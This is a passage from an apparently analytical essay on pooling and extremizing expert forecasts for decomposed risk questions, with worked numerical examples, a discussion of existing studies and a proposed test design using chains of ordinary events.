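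No published study appears to have scored node-first against output pooling on decomposed questions with known outcomes, for either human forecasters or language models. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) comes close. In that study, panels of five language-model "experts" predicted how often AI agents succeed at security tasks, and the two strongest models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the study scored individual quantities, which Lorenz and Fritz describe as inputs for a risk model, and not a harm calculated from several of them. Small errors in the inputs can produce a large error in the result. If the true probability is 0.2 at each of three steps and a panel estimates 0.25, the calculated probability of harm is about 0.016 instead of 0.008.

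The success of the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus doesn't automatically carry over to output pooling either. In an earlier post, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla recommends the mean of probabilities (the linear rule) for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. A mixture over experts treats their models as mutually exclusive, so on that reading output pooling calls for the linear rule, despite its poorer record on Metaculus. If each expert's total is instead a considered view that already allows for being wrong, the Metaculus results are more relevant.

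Extremizing adds a further choice of order. Suppose a panel's pooled figure is 0.7 at each of three steps, and the analyst uses a factor of 2.5, close to the tournament's best for experts:

| Where the analyst extremizes | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.34 |
| At each step | 0.71 |
| Only at the end | 0.16 |

Extremizing each step raises its probability, because each step is more likely than not, and the three increases compound. Extremizing at the end lowers the probability of harm, because the harm is less likely than not. In the running example, the same factor leaves the node-first answer at 0.125, because every pooled step is exactly 0.5, but lowers the linear output pool from 0.26 to 0.07, below the node-first answer. A factor of √3 lowers the pool only to 0.14, which is still slightly above 0.125.

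Pushing the average forecast away from one half is also wrong for rare steps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a 30% average forecast of rain where it rains on 20% of days. The forecasters' evidence makes rain more likely than usual, so the analyst should raise the figure, but pushing away from one half lowers it. Suppose attackers complete some step in 2% of comparable cases and a panel gives it 10%. With a factor of √3, pushing away from the base rate gives 28%, while pushing away from one half gives 2.2%. The analyst needs a base rate to do this, and nobody knows the base rate for a step that has never been tried.

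*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies the tournament result to a question of this kind. It argues that ten essays with different sources, all putting transformative AGI within 20 years at about 20%, might justify an estimate of 10% or even 7%. This assumes 50% is the right starting point for a technology nobody has built. If the starting point were below 20%, the same essays would be a reason to raise the estimate above 20%.

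The missing scores will not come from the harms that matter most. Lorenz and Fritz point out that any single outcome is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates. Also, until a catastrophe happens, the procedure that gave the lowest probability will get the best score, whether or not it was the best estimate. For the nine reviewers' judgments of Carlsmith's six premises, that would be logarithmic pooling at the output, which gave 1.3%.

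### A test that would settle more

A direct test needs chains of ordinary events that resolve within months, such as a bill passing a committee, then a full vote, then getting a signature. It could run like this:

1. Every forecaster gives a probability for each step, conditional on the earlier ones, and a separate direct probability for the final event. Nobody skips a step.
2. Before any question resolves, the analyst fixes the expert weights, the division into steps and any extremizing factor, using other questions to choose them.
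3. The analyst calculates the final probability in both orders, with the linear and the logarithmic pool, and scores all four results against the outcome with both the Brier and the log score.
4. Whenever step 1 happens, the analyst also scores the two orders' figures for step 2, and likewise for step 3. In the running example these are 0.5 node-first and 0.68 for the linear output pool at step 2.

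The results should be reported separately for chains where forecasters who give high probabilities at one step tend to give high ones at the next, and for chains where they tend to give low ones at the next. The linear orders differ in opposite directions in the two groups, so a procedure could not forecast better in both just by giving higher figures, unless events in general were likelier than the panel thought. Dividing the same chain into three steps for some forecasters and six for others would test how much the division matters. Comparing the results with the direct probabilities would show whether decomposing the question helped.

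Language models could answer thousands of such questions cheaply, provided the events happen after the models' training data end. But copies of one model given different instructions may share most of their errors, so results from them might not hold for a human panel.

The main obstacle to testing these methods is the number of questions needed. If the linear output pool's probability of 0.26 were right and node-first pooling gave 0.125 for every chain, the analyst would need about 330 independent chains for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores at the 5% significance level. For a gap like the reviewers', 11.2% against 5.6%, the analyst would need about 1,000. A real tournament would need more, because chains that depend on the same election or war are not independent.
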